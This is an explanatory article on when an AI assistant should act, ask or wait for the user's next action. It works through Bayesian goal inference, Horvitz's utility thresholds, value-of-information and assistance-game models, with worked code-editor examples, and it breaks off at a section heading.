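# When an AI assistant should wait for the user's next action instead of acting or asking

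## Three choices for an assistant: act, ask or wait

An AI assistant often has to decide what to do before it is clear what the user wants. It can act on its best guess, ask a question, or wait and learn from what the user does next. Researchers in human–computer interaction have studied this choice since the 1990s, first with email software and robots and more recently with agents built on large language models, which can operate other software for the user.

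A programmer working in a code editor types `function loadUsers() {`, presses Enter and pauses. The name fits at least two functions, one that reads a list of users from a file and one that fetches the list from a server. The editor could write the whole function for the likelier case, ask where the users are stored, or wait for the programmer to type more. GitHub Copilot, a widely used AI coding tool, normally takes the first option. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes how a pause inside a new function brings up dimmed text at the cursor, which the programmer accepts with Tab, dismisses with Escape or ignores by typing on. In an example from GitHub, typing `int CalculateDaysBetweenDates(` brings up an entire function body.

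The programmer's *intent*, or goal, is the outcome they want. The editor cannot observe it directly, so it relies on a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the programmer's possible goals. *Initiative* means making the next move without being told to, and in *mixed-initiative interaction* either side may do so. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to a computer tutoring system that Carbonell described in 1970, and they report that the field has never settled on one definition. Their own strict definition requires each party to have the authority to take the initiative from the other. The looser sense above covers an editor that can suggest code but cannot stop anyone from typing.

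### How an action changes a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for learning from an action:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

After the user acts, the assistant multiplies each goal's previous probability by how likely someone with that goal would be to take that action. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one (the symbol ∝ stands for this rescaling).

Suppose that when the programmer pauses, the editor puts the chance that they want to read a file at 60% and the chance that they want to call a server at 40%. The programmer then types `const response =`. Say that 5% of people reading a file would begin this way, against 60% of people calling a server. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.03 for the file and 0.24 for the server, which rescales to a probability of about 89% for the server. In this invented example, one line changes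 the editor's best guess from the file to the server and cuts its chance of being wrong from 40% to about 11%.

An *informative action* is one that is much more likely under one goal than under the others. The ratio between the likelihoods, here twelve to one, determines how much the action changes the belief. A blank line does not change the belief, however long the editor waited for it, because people with either goal are equally likely to type one.

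Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same rule to language-model assistants, multiplying in another likelihood each time the user says or does something. The likelihood is hard to calculate because it requires a model of how people with each goal behave. Nobody can list every goal that an English sentence might express, so their program keeps a handful of candidate goals, which a language model proposes and scores. Researchers have built many other goal-inference models, but with any of them, if the model of the user is poor, more observation can make an assistant more confident without making it more accurate.

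### What counts as waiting

An assistant that is waiting shows nothing on the screen, just like one that has refused, is slow, or has its suggestions switched off. The difference is that the waiting assistant keeps observing, and its next move depends on what it sees.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, treats silence as one of four modes, alongside asking, assisting (offering something the user can reject) and acting. In its mathematics, the value of silence includes the option to observe further and step in later. Silence in this sense differs from refusal, which gives up that option, and from idleness, in which the assistant stops observing. Copilot is idle, for example, after a programmer presses its Snooze button, which stops suggestions for five minutes no matter what appears in the file.

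Delaying a suggestion can be mistaken for waiting to see what the user does next. Visual Studio Code has a setting for the minimum time, in milliseconds, before a suggestion appears, with a default of zero. Raising it delays every suggestion by the same amount, whether the function's name leaves one plausible body or twenty. A delay can also be useful when the assistant is already sure of the goal, because the user may be busy. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz timed people reading email and found that they preferred to spend more time on longer messages before accepting help with scheduling, up to a limit.

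Some recent designs give the agent an explicit command for waiting. The agent in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) can send the user a proposal or call a function named "wait". It is instructed to wait when the user's intent is unclear or it needs more observations.

An assistant that waits for good reasons can still look broken, because users see only its silence. For *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built an assistant called SpotMe that followed people's screens, speech and clicks while they explored a public data dashboard. At each point, it chose whether to stay silent, ask a question or help directly. Three of the 16 participants at first thought its deliberate silences were lag, or that it would not act until someone addressed it. They changed their minds after reading a log of the moments when SpotMe had decided to stay quiet. The study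 was a staged session with a small sample, but the same problem plausibly occurs well outside it.

### Guessing, asking and watching

Acting, asking and waiting rely on different sources of information. An assistant that acts guesses what the user wants from the context it already has, such as the surrounding code and other open files. The guess is immediate and takes no effort from the user unless it is wrong. Horvitz's list of the main problems with software agents starts with poor guessing about users' goals and includes poor timing a little further down.

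The harm done by a wrong guess varies widely. An unwanted line of grey text wastes only a glance. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave a more serious example, in which a message meant for a user's spouse goes to an ex. The passage, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, told models to weigh such mistakes against the time wasted on trivial questions, and in most cases to attempt the task and mention what further information would help.

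Asking is a more direct way to learn what the user wants, provided that the user knows the answer and can state it, but it interrupts them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize their assistant for the effort of reading a question and writing a reply, as well as for any wrong action the user receives. One of SpotMe's users expected that answering an offer every time would become "tedious and annoying", and preferred direct help that could be ignored. Tang and colleagues show that a question has no value as a source of information if no possible answer would change the assistant's belief, its permissions or the value of its later actions, though asking may still be polite.

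An assistant can learn by acting, because people correct its mistakes. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct an answer with little effort, their program often calculated that asking a question would be no better than answering immediately and taking the correction. But the program compares only asking and acting, with no option to wait and learn from what the user does next.

If the assistant waits for the next action, the user doesn't have to answer a question but does have to do the work that help would have saved, such as typing the next line. The delay also depends on the user. In an editor, the next action may be a keystroke away, but a home assistant unsure whether to close the blinds against the afternoon sun may have to wait until the next afternoon. Reliability depends on the action. Typing `const response =` made it mostly clear what the user wanted, which a blank line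 would not have done at all.

The best source of information depends partly on why the assistant is unsure. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home assistant. If its prediction rests mostly on what other people do, it might ask about this person's general habits. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, taking another reading may be better than interrupting the person. And if the person has no fixed preference, neither asking nor watching longer will produce one, so the assistant might as well choose the option that is easiest to reverse. The paper proposes this without experimental evidence, but the last case shows that waiting helps only while there is still something to learn by observing.

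### What actions reveal, and where they mislead

One reason to watch people instead of asking them is that many goals are hard to state. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) points out that much of human intent is tacit, meaning that people sense what they want but struggle to express it precisely, and that working out what help to request takes mental effort. Market research has a similar problem. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), interviews and surveys can bring out only what respondents can put into words, and consumers in 2006 could not have asked for a touchscreen phone. Researchers find such wants by watching people work around the products they already have.

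*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI through written prompts or through choices. The choices predicted better, and as few as two matched the predictive value of a prompt. Most of the gap arose because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one, so a user's confidence in a written instruction is weak evidence that the instruction is complete. Choices in an experiment are clearer than behaviour at work, though, so the result supports learning from decisions more firmly than learning from stray clicks.

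Actions at work are sometimes just as clear. If a programmer renames a class from `Point` to `Point3D`, they almost certainly plan to add a third coordinate. Copilot suggests a `z` variable and then adds `z` to the distance calculation, without the programmer having to explain anything.

Other actions are easy to misread. Someone who clicks back and forth across a dashboard may be lost or happily exploring, and the clicks can look much the same. Khan and colleagues showed participants what SpotMe had sensed, but five still questioned how it got from those signals to a conclusion about their needs. One wondered whether it had measured the time between clicks or judged how calmly the cursor moved. People also make mistakes, or act for reasons that no sensor detects.

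Users also adapt to being watched. One participant highlighted text "on purpose", knowing that SpotMe looked for clicks. Another, imagining the assistant without its microphone, expected to have to scroll and press more deliberately and found the prospect tiring. Such deliberate signals may be easier to interpret, but they take extra effort from the user, much as answering a question would.

The assistant's suggestions can also influence the actions it uses to infer the user's goal. One participant worried that a suggestion about where to look next would create "a certain agenda". If the user then looks there, the action reflects the suggestion as well as the original goal, so the assistant would be wrong to treat it as independent confirmation of that goal.

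### Agents against direct manipulation

The idea that initiative should pass back and forth between user and program came to interface design from a 1990s dispute between advocates of direct manipulation and advocates of interface agents. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and immediately see the effect of each small, reversible action. Interface agents are programs that learn a user's habits and do things unprompted. Their best-known advocate was Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents the debates they held at two conferences that year.

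Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do and to take responsibility for the result. One of his examples was FilmFinder, which showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart and let people filter them with sliders. He warned that operators of cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to turn off automation when they are unsure how it will behave. Maes replied that computing had become too large and changeable for anyone to manage by hand, and that people would have to delegate. She said she would not want to repair a car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

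Much of the disagreement came from differences in how much harm a wrong guess could do. Maes acknowledged that she had concentrated on applications where errors do little harm, such as a web agent that recommends pages. In Shneiderman's control rooms, an error could do serious harm. Their positions were also closer than advertised. Maes called the approaches complementary and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent watched the user's choices and highlighted promising parts of the chart. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, as long as the adaptation was hidden and the interface stayed predictable.

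Mixed-initiative design combines direct user control with automation. Horvitz's essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* called for this combination instead of a choice between the two. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), Hearst suggested that mixed-initiative design might be the missing link between artificial intelligence and interface research.

Horvitz's own system, LookOut, read the email message a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), the probability of the goal given the evidence. Two thresholds on that probability determined whether LookOut would go ahead with the scheduling, open a dialogue, or "simply wait" while the user carried on working. In this design, waiting was an option with its own expected value. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observes that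 the old tension has returned with language-model agents that operate ordinary software.

### The editor and the robot arm

The code editor is one of two settings that are especially useful for studying whether to act, ask or wait, because the programmer's goals change from line to line and software can log every suggestion and the programmer's response to it.

The other is a robot arm that a person steers, often with a joystick. If a cup and a bowl sit side by side on a table, the first push of the joystick sends the arm towards both. The robot could pick the cup and complete the reach, ask which object the person wants, or follow the joystick a little further until the path bends towards one of them. Engineers call this combination of a person's steering and the robot's own assistance *shared autonomy*. Taking the initiative here can mean moving the arm a few centimetres, although Jiang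 and Arkin use the word "initiative" for everything from controlling a robot's motion to setting a mission's goals.

A programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion by continuing to type, but a robot arm that has mistakenly moved towards the bowl has to move back. Meanwhile, the person's next push is partly a reaction to the robot's movement, so it is weaker evidence of what the person originally wanted.

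## Deciding when waiting is worth the delay

An assistant needs more than a belief about what the user wants to decide whether to act, because a wrong text suggestion and a wrong movement of a robot arm do different amounts of harm. In 1999, Horvitz published a rule that combines this belief with the benefits and drawbacks of helping. The rule compares the assistant's options at a single moment. Later models also include the value of what the assistant could learn by waiting, which can make waiting a better choice than acting or asking.

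### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz considers one possible goal, such as scheduling a meeting, and one service that would help with it. The user either has the goal (G) or does not, and the assistant either acts or does not. Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user:

- u(act, G): the user wants help and gets it.
- u(act, not G): the user gets help they do not want.
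- u(no act, G): the user wants help and gets none.
- u(no act, not G): the assistant leaves alone a user who wants no help.

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence so far. Weighting the utilities by their probabilities gives the expected utility (EU) of each choice:

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

EU(no act) = p × u(no act, G) + (1 − p) × u(no act, not G)

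Plotted against p, both are straight lines. They cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*, and the assistant should act only if p is above it. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The harm of unwanted help is the utility it loses, u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G). The benefit of wanted help is the utility it gains, u(act, G) − u(no act, G). If the harm and benefit are equal, the assistant should act when the goal is more likely than not. If the harm is a ninth of the benefit, the assistant should act when the probability of the goal is above 10%.

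Suppose, using invented numbers, that wanted help has a utility of 1, as does leaving alone someone who wants none. Missing a chance to help has a utility of 0.4, and unwanted help has a utility of 0.6. The harm from unwanted help is then 0.4 and the benefit of wanted help is 0.6, so the threshold p* is 40%. Unwanted help does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else. Lowering its utility to 0.1 raises the harm to 0.9 and p* to 60%. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't arrive. If the utility of a missed chance falls from 0.4 to 0 and the other values stay as they were at the start, p* drops to about 29%. For a user who is both concentrating and in a hurry, the two effects partly cancel, and p* is about 47%. Horvitz describes both effects and adds that a larger screen can lower the threshold because an unwanted window gets in the way less.

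Asking adds a third line to the graph. A question usually bothers a user who doesn't want help less than an unwanted action would, but it's usually worse than just helping a user who does. If asking has a utility of 0.85 whether or not the user wants help, then with the original numbers the assistant should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 62.5%, and act above that. If asking had a utility of only 0.75, it would never be the best choice, and the assistant should again do nothing below 40% and act above it.

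A designer can set the thresholds directly without specifying utilities, although any threshold implies some view of how bad mistakes are. Code editors can use a similar cutoff to decide whether to show a suggestion.

### LookOut and its timing

Horvitz's scheduling assistant, LookOut, applied these thresholds inside Microsoft's Outlook email program. It estimated the probability of the goal with a text classifier called a support vector machine, which learns to separate two groups of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Its initial training set contained about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

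LookOut waited when the probability was below the lower threshold, and the user could click an icon to call it. Between the two thresholds, it asked a question. Depending on the settings, the question came in an ordinary dialogue box or from an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user ignored the character, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if the probability was higher or if it heard the user say "hmmm".

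When the probability was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not find an exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month. Even when LookOut was wrong, the user usually ended up near the right part of the calendar. This reduced the harm of a mistake, which in Horvitz's formula lowers the probability needed to justify acting. Users could change the utilities or the thresholds.

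Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called the scheduling service by hand, to decide when LookOut should step in. The delay increased with message length along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs and then levels off. The published graph shows a sample from one user, with axes that run to 2,500 bytes of text and ten seconds of delay. LookOut came with a default timing model based on these studies and could also fit a new one to each user's behaviour.

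The delay did little to reveal the user's goal, because LookOut calculated its probability from the message's text, which didn't change while the user read it. LookOut also learned from what users did next. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as a relevant example for later training, which could improve its predictions for later messages but not for the current one. Horvitz reports no figures on how often the predictions were right, so LookOut is stronger evidence that the rule can run in a working program than that it helped users.

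### What a decision at one moment leaves out

In Horvitz's formula, the utility of not acting depends only on whether the user has the goal now, not on what their next action might reveal. LookOut could still help later, since it made a new decision as the user opened and closed messages, but the utility of doing nothing did not include that possibility. The omission matters most when the user is about to make their goal obvious, as when a programmer is about to type `const response =`.

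Horvitz and three co-authors later included the missing value in the Assistant, a kiosk outside a Microsoft employee's office with an animated face, a camera and a microphone (Rosenthal, Bohus and colleagues, 2013, *Look versus Leap*). It could greet visitors, tell them when the employee would be back and take messages. An earlier version spoke only to people who walked up and stood in front of it, so it missed visitors who sat down nearby to wait. The new version had to decide whether to speak first to someone who might just be passing.

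The value of acting was the expected reward of the best immediate choice, either speaking or deciding not to speak. Both of those choices ended the decision. Waiting kept it open, and for a belief b its value was:

V(wait, b) = reward of waiting + expected value of the best choice at the next belief

After the assistant waits and updates its belief, the best choice may be to wait again. Calculating the value of waiting exactly therefore means following every possible sequence of future observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Rosenthal and colleagues simplified the problem by considering a single wait of between 1 and 100 seconds, followed by a decision. They predicted the kiosk's future belief directly, without predicting every image and sound it would receive.

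The employee supplied the utilities. For a visitor who was not walking up to the kiosk, speaking scored 0.75 if the visitor was looking for the employee and 0.10 if not. Deciding not to speak scored 0.25 and 1 in the same two cases. Under Horvitz's formula, these utilities give a threshold of about 64%, so speaking is better than not speaking only if the probability that the visitor is looking for the employee is higher than that.

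Rosenthal and colleagues trace an example in which a visitor walked towards the kiosk. At one point, the probability that the visitor was looking for the employee was 33%. The visitor's face was getting larger in the picture, so the kiosk would soon be able to estimate more accurately who they were. It calculated that waiting about three seconds was best. Shortly afterwards, speaking began to score higher than deciding not to speak, but waiting still scored higher than either.

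The visitor then walked past and sat down. They were no longer getting closer, so the kiosk could learn little more by looking. The best option was then to send a picture to human volunteers, at a cost of 0.05, and ask whether this was the person in the employee's calendar. The volunteers confirmed it a few seconds later, and the kiosk spoke to the visitor.

Waiting also carried the risk that the visitor would leave. In the model, people passing through the corridor stayed in view for about 4 seconds on average, and people who sat down stayed for about 300. The researchers chose these figures and the rules for predicting future beliefs by hand. They illustrate the method with one visitor, an example that shows how a working system can calculate the value of waiting but not how much visitors gained from the change.

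### Silence with the option to help later

Tang and colleagues extend the calculation to an assistant that chooses repeatedly among their four modes, from silence to acting. Leaving out some terms for budgets and permissions, the value of taking option a with belief b is:

Q(b, a) = expected value of [r + γ × V(b′)]

Here r is the immediate reward minus costs such as interruption, mistakes and loss of privacy. The belief after the next observation is b′, and V(b′) is the value of making the best choices from then on. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The value of silence includes the option to help later because V(b′) covers all later choices.

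The *intervention advantage* is the value of the best available option other than silence, minus the value of silence:

Δ(b) = max Q(b, a) − Q(b, silent)

The assistant should stay silent unless Δ, the intervention advantage, is positive. A high probability that the user needs help is therefore not enough to justify stepping in. Two users may be equally likely to need help, but if the assistant has a good draft ready for one and a risky guess for the other, Δ may be positive only for the first. In the full model, an action that requires the user's authorisation is not an option until the user has authorised it, however large its expected benefit.

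Tang and colleagues show that Horvitz's thresholds are a special case of this model, in which the assistant looks only one step ahead and the value of every option changes linearly with the probability of need. In other cases, a fixed threshold may give the wrong answer.

They also define the pure value of a question as a source of information:

value of question = expected V₀ after the answer − V₀ now − cost of asking

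V₀ is the best the assistant could do without asking that question, so an answer that only makes the assistant more certain may be worth nothing. An experiment by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues supports choosing questions by how much their answers would improve the response. Their program used an estimate of that improvement to decide whether to ask about ambiguous queries, while two alternatives asked questions to reduce uncertainty. With one of the language models tested, and when users could not correct the response, the alternatives produced responses of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A language model played the user, so the experiment did not measure how much the extra questions would annoy people.

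The full model by Tang and colleagues is harder to use than a threshold because someone has to predict how users will behave after each option. They offer it mainly as a common way to describe and compare assistants. Some systems use a simpler approximation. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), which describes a shop assistant built on AI models, includes "Hold" among the possible actions. For each action, including Hold, a model predicts the customer's next state and the likely benefits and risks, but only one step ahead. Holding might let a customer go on comparing two products alone, while an early recommendation might come before their preferences are clear.

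### A worked comparison

We can compare all three choices using the example of the programmer who typed `function loadUsers() {`. As before, the editor estimates a 60% chance that they want to read a file (goal A) and a 40% chance that they want to call a server (goal B). The right help is worth 10 points to the programmer, the wrong help is worth −10, and no help is worth 0.

If the editor acts now, it should choose A. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

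Asking subtracts 4 points for the interruption and the effort of answering. If the programmer always answers correctly, the editor gives the right help, so asking is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points.

Waiting costs 1 point. Suppose that the programmer's next move matches their goal with probability 0.9, so that someone with goal A makes an A-like move nine times out of ten, and likewise for B. Bayes' rule gives the belief after each move:

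- An A-like move has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. After it, the probability of A is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93.
- A B-like move has a probability of 0.42. After it, the probability of B is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

In both cases the editor should help with the goal the move suggests. It will be right 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. Subtracting 1 point for the delay leaves 7, so waiting is the best choice.

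The *value of waiting* is the expected gain from deciding after the user's next action, minus the loss from the delay. Compared with acting now, the gain is 6 points and the loss is 1, so the value of waiting is 5.

Horvitz's rule gives different answers for the same programmer depending on what the editor can do. If the editor can only act or do nothing, the threshold for acting on A is 50%, so it should act at 60%. If it can also ask, it should ask until the probability of one of the goals reaches 80%. Waiting is the best choice only when the value of silence includes the chance to help after the programmer's next move. In Tang and colleagues' terms, with no discounting, silence is worth 7 and the best alternative, asking, is worth 6, so the intervention advantage is −1.

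The pure value of the question also depends on whether the editor can wait. If the editor's only alternative to asking is to act immediately, the question is worth 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 points. If it can also wait, the question is worth 10 − 7 − 4 = −1. An analysis that leaves out waiting can therefore make a question look useful when the programmer was about to answer it by typing.

On average, waiting leaves the editor's confidence in A unchanged. An A-like move raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.93 and a B-like move lowers it to 0.14, but the average, weighted by how likely each move is, is still 0.60. The editor still benefits from waiting because it can switch to B after a B-like move. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which analyses when escalating a problem is worthwhile for a language-model agent, compares this to a stock option. An option can be valuable even if the share price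 is expected to stay the same, because its owner can decide after seeing which way the price moves. The off-switch game, a formal model in which a machine can let a human decide first, relies on the same kind of reasoning.

If the next move matches the goal with probability q, waiting is worth 20q − 11 points, as long as q is above 0.6. Waiting beats acting when q exceeds 0.65 and beats asking when q exceeds 0.85. These thresholds assume that the editor has to help after the move. If it could also ask at that point, the threshold for waiting to beat asking would fall to about 0.84. When q is 0.6 or less, even a B-like move would not make B the likelier goal. The editor would help with A whichever move it saw, so waiting would only lose points to the delay.

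The following table changes one assumption at a time. "Wait" means waiting for one move and then helping.

| Case | Act now | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| The next move matches the goal only 70% of the time | 2 | 6 | 3 | Ask |
| Delay costs 3 points | 2 | 6 | 5 | Ask |
| Wrong help is worth −30 | −6 | 6 | 5 | Ask |
| Wrong help costs 2 points, and the right help follows | 9.2 | 6 | 8.8 | Act |
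| The next move does 30% of the work | 2 | 6 | 4.3 | Ask |

In the last case, the right help is worth only 7 points by the time it arrives. Waiting gives 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 4.3, so asking is better even though the programmer's move is just as informative as before.

### The conditions for waiting

Waiting is worthwhile only if the user's next action is informative enough to change what the assistant does. Waiting helped the kiosk while the visitor was coming closer, but stopped helping once they sat down. To keep an assistant from endlessly watching someone who has no fixed preference, An and colleagues draw on a method for training agents to explore. The method rewards an agent for improving its predictions rather than for seeking out whatever it predicts worst. An assistant may also struggle to learn from its own records how informative an action is, because it never sees how people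 would have reacted to help it withheld.

The loss from delay also has to be small. In the original example, waiting beats asking only if the delay loses less than 2 points, and it beats acting only if the delay loses less than 6. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) defines this loss as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, which it simplifies for email alerts to a rate of loss multiplied by time. If a message has a 30% chance of being urgent, and each minute of delay loses 2 points if it is urgent and 0.1 if it isn't, the expected loss is 0.67 points a minute. If the user would check their email in five minutes anyway, an immediate alert saves about 3.4 points and is worthwhile if the interruption loses less than that. The calculation uses the same probabilities before and after the delay, so it leaves out what the assistant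 might learn by waiting.

Waiting for a better moment to interrupt someone often adds only a short delay. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani analysed 4,803 periods in which 113 Microsoft employees counted as busy under rules they had set themselves. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes. The researchers also examined two employees' email and found that holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. These figures show how soon people become free to look at a message, not how soon their actions reveal a goal, which probably varies much more from task to task.

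The more harm a mistake would do, the better waiting is compared with acting, but if the harm is great enough, asking is better than waiting. In the example, each extra point of harm from wrong help increases waiting's advantage over acting by 0.3 points, because waiting reduces the chance of a mistake from 40% to 10%. Since a 10% chance remains, asking immediately is better than any plan that starts by waiting once wrong help does more than about 23 points of harm, assuming that the user's answer is reliable. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, acting can be best, as the table shows. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct wrong answers, their method was the only one in the comparison that then sought less clarification overall, counting both questions and corrections.

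Finally, there has to be enough work left to help with. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly information loses its value during a task. They gave language-model agents incomplete instructions, then supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. In one set of tasks that required software tools, when the missing information was the goal itself, agents that never received it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of the tasks. Receiving it after 10% of the steps raised this to 78%, close to the 80% for agents with complete instructions from the start. Receiving it after 30% of the steps raised it only to 50%, and receiving it after 70% made no improvement.

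Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much earlier work depends on the missing fact. An agent that misunderstands the goal may have to redo almost everything, while one that doesn't know which data to use can often find out by exploring.

The agents in that experiment kept working while they lacked the information, so part of the loss came from their own mistakes. An assistant that waits avoids those mistakes, but has less left to do as the user makes progress. In the programmer's case, waiting is worse than asking if the revealing move completes more than about 11% of the work, and worse than acting immediately if it completes more than about 56%.

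## Formal models in which the human chooses first

The programmer example used a fixed probability that the next move would match the goal. In other models, the person is a second decision-maker who wants the assistant to succeed and may act differently because it is watching. The best known is the *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows.

### One reward, known to one player

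Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a robot. At the start, chance selects a state of the world, s, and a value θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ and the robot does not, although both know how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the current state, choose actions and receive the same reward:

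R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ)

They then see each other's action, and the two actions together determine how likely each next state is. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The robot gets no extra reward for learning θ, but it can help more if it knows θ, so it benefits from watching the human and the human benefits from being understood. Each human action therefore contributes to the task and gives the robot evidence about θ.

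Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that the paper builds on, infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with it. First, a robot that watches people in the morning may learn that they want coffee, but it should bring them coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if the robot were not there, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

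Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint plan depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot need not keep the whole history. The proof turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see part of the situation. As in Tang and colleagues' model, the best plan already accounts for the value of waiting. But the proof assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

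### Hidden goals and a greedy helper

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an older model in which only the assistant plans. The user picks one goal from a finite list and then takes turns with the assistant, which sees everything except the goal and may do nothing on its turn. The user follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. Unlike the human in an assistance game, this user never changes their behaviour to inform the assistant.

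Even so, finding the assistant's best plan is hard. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if the outcome of every action is certain. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method solves them in polynomial time. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the user's actions are random and reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues argue that in practice a user's first few actions often reveal the goal even if the assistant does nothing, so the assistant often doesn't need to plan how to gather information.

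They also analyse a simpler version of the problem, in which the assistant offers help with one possible action before each of the user's actions, for instance by opening a door or showing a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the user's goal, the user accepts and gains 1 point. If not, the user ignores the offer and loses nothing. A greedy helper keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done, and always offers the help most likely to suit the user's goal, given that the goal is on that list.

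Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. The user would have accepted an offer that suited their goal, so the rejection rules out every goal the offer suited. If those goals held at least half of the probability, the rejection removes at least half. If they held less than half, the action the user took instead must also suit goals holding less than half, because otherwise the helper would have offered that action. Only goals which that action suits remain possible, so more than half of the probability is removed.

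If the true goal had a starting probability of p, the helper therefore makes at most log₂(1/p) wrong offers. That limit is four with 16 equally likely folders and ten with 1,024. Fern and Tadepalli also describe a problem in which every possible helper makes at least half that many wrong offers on average.

The greedy helper never waits, so this result supports acting early when wrong help is harmless. If every wrong offer interrupted the user, ten of them might be worse than no help. Fern and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for their general model, in which help can do harm.

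*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer guarantee for people and assistants who interact many times. In each round, the human sees a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the human's actions. If both follow suitable learning algorithms, they achieve about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint plan, minus a shortfall whose average per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger percentage is computationally intractable. Because the human has to follow an algorithm too, the result is better evidence of what is possible than of how ordinary users will fare.

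### Starting with work that suits every goal

An assistant can often do part of a task while it waits to learn about the rest. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and cannot answer questions. The robot does not know which filling the person wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it can make the crust now and leave the filling until the person is back.

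Shah and colleagues contrast this robot with systems that first learn what a person wants and then act on that. Once such a system starts acting, it plans as if it will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to leave the filling until later. An agent that learns while helping can plan around information it does not have yet, so it can make the crust now and wait to make the filling until it learns what the person wants.

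An assistant that acts before it knows the user's goal can also close off options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses a game in which the assistant learns the true reward only after a delay. The best policy balances the reward the assistant expects now against its ability to pursue many possible goals later.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two helpers in simulated puzzles with doors, keys and gems. One picks a single goal at random, weighted by probability, and the other chooses the action with the lowest average cost across all the goals. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, the averaging helper kept both reachable. But it acted confidently even when it was very unsure of the goal. In one puzzle where its inferences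 were wrong, it failed, while the random helper sometimes succeeded. Keeping options open doesn't protect a goal that the assistant has mistakenly dismissed.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

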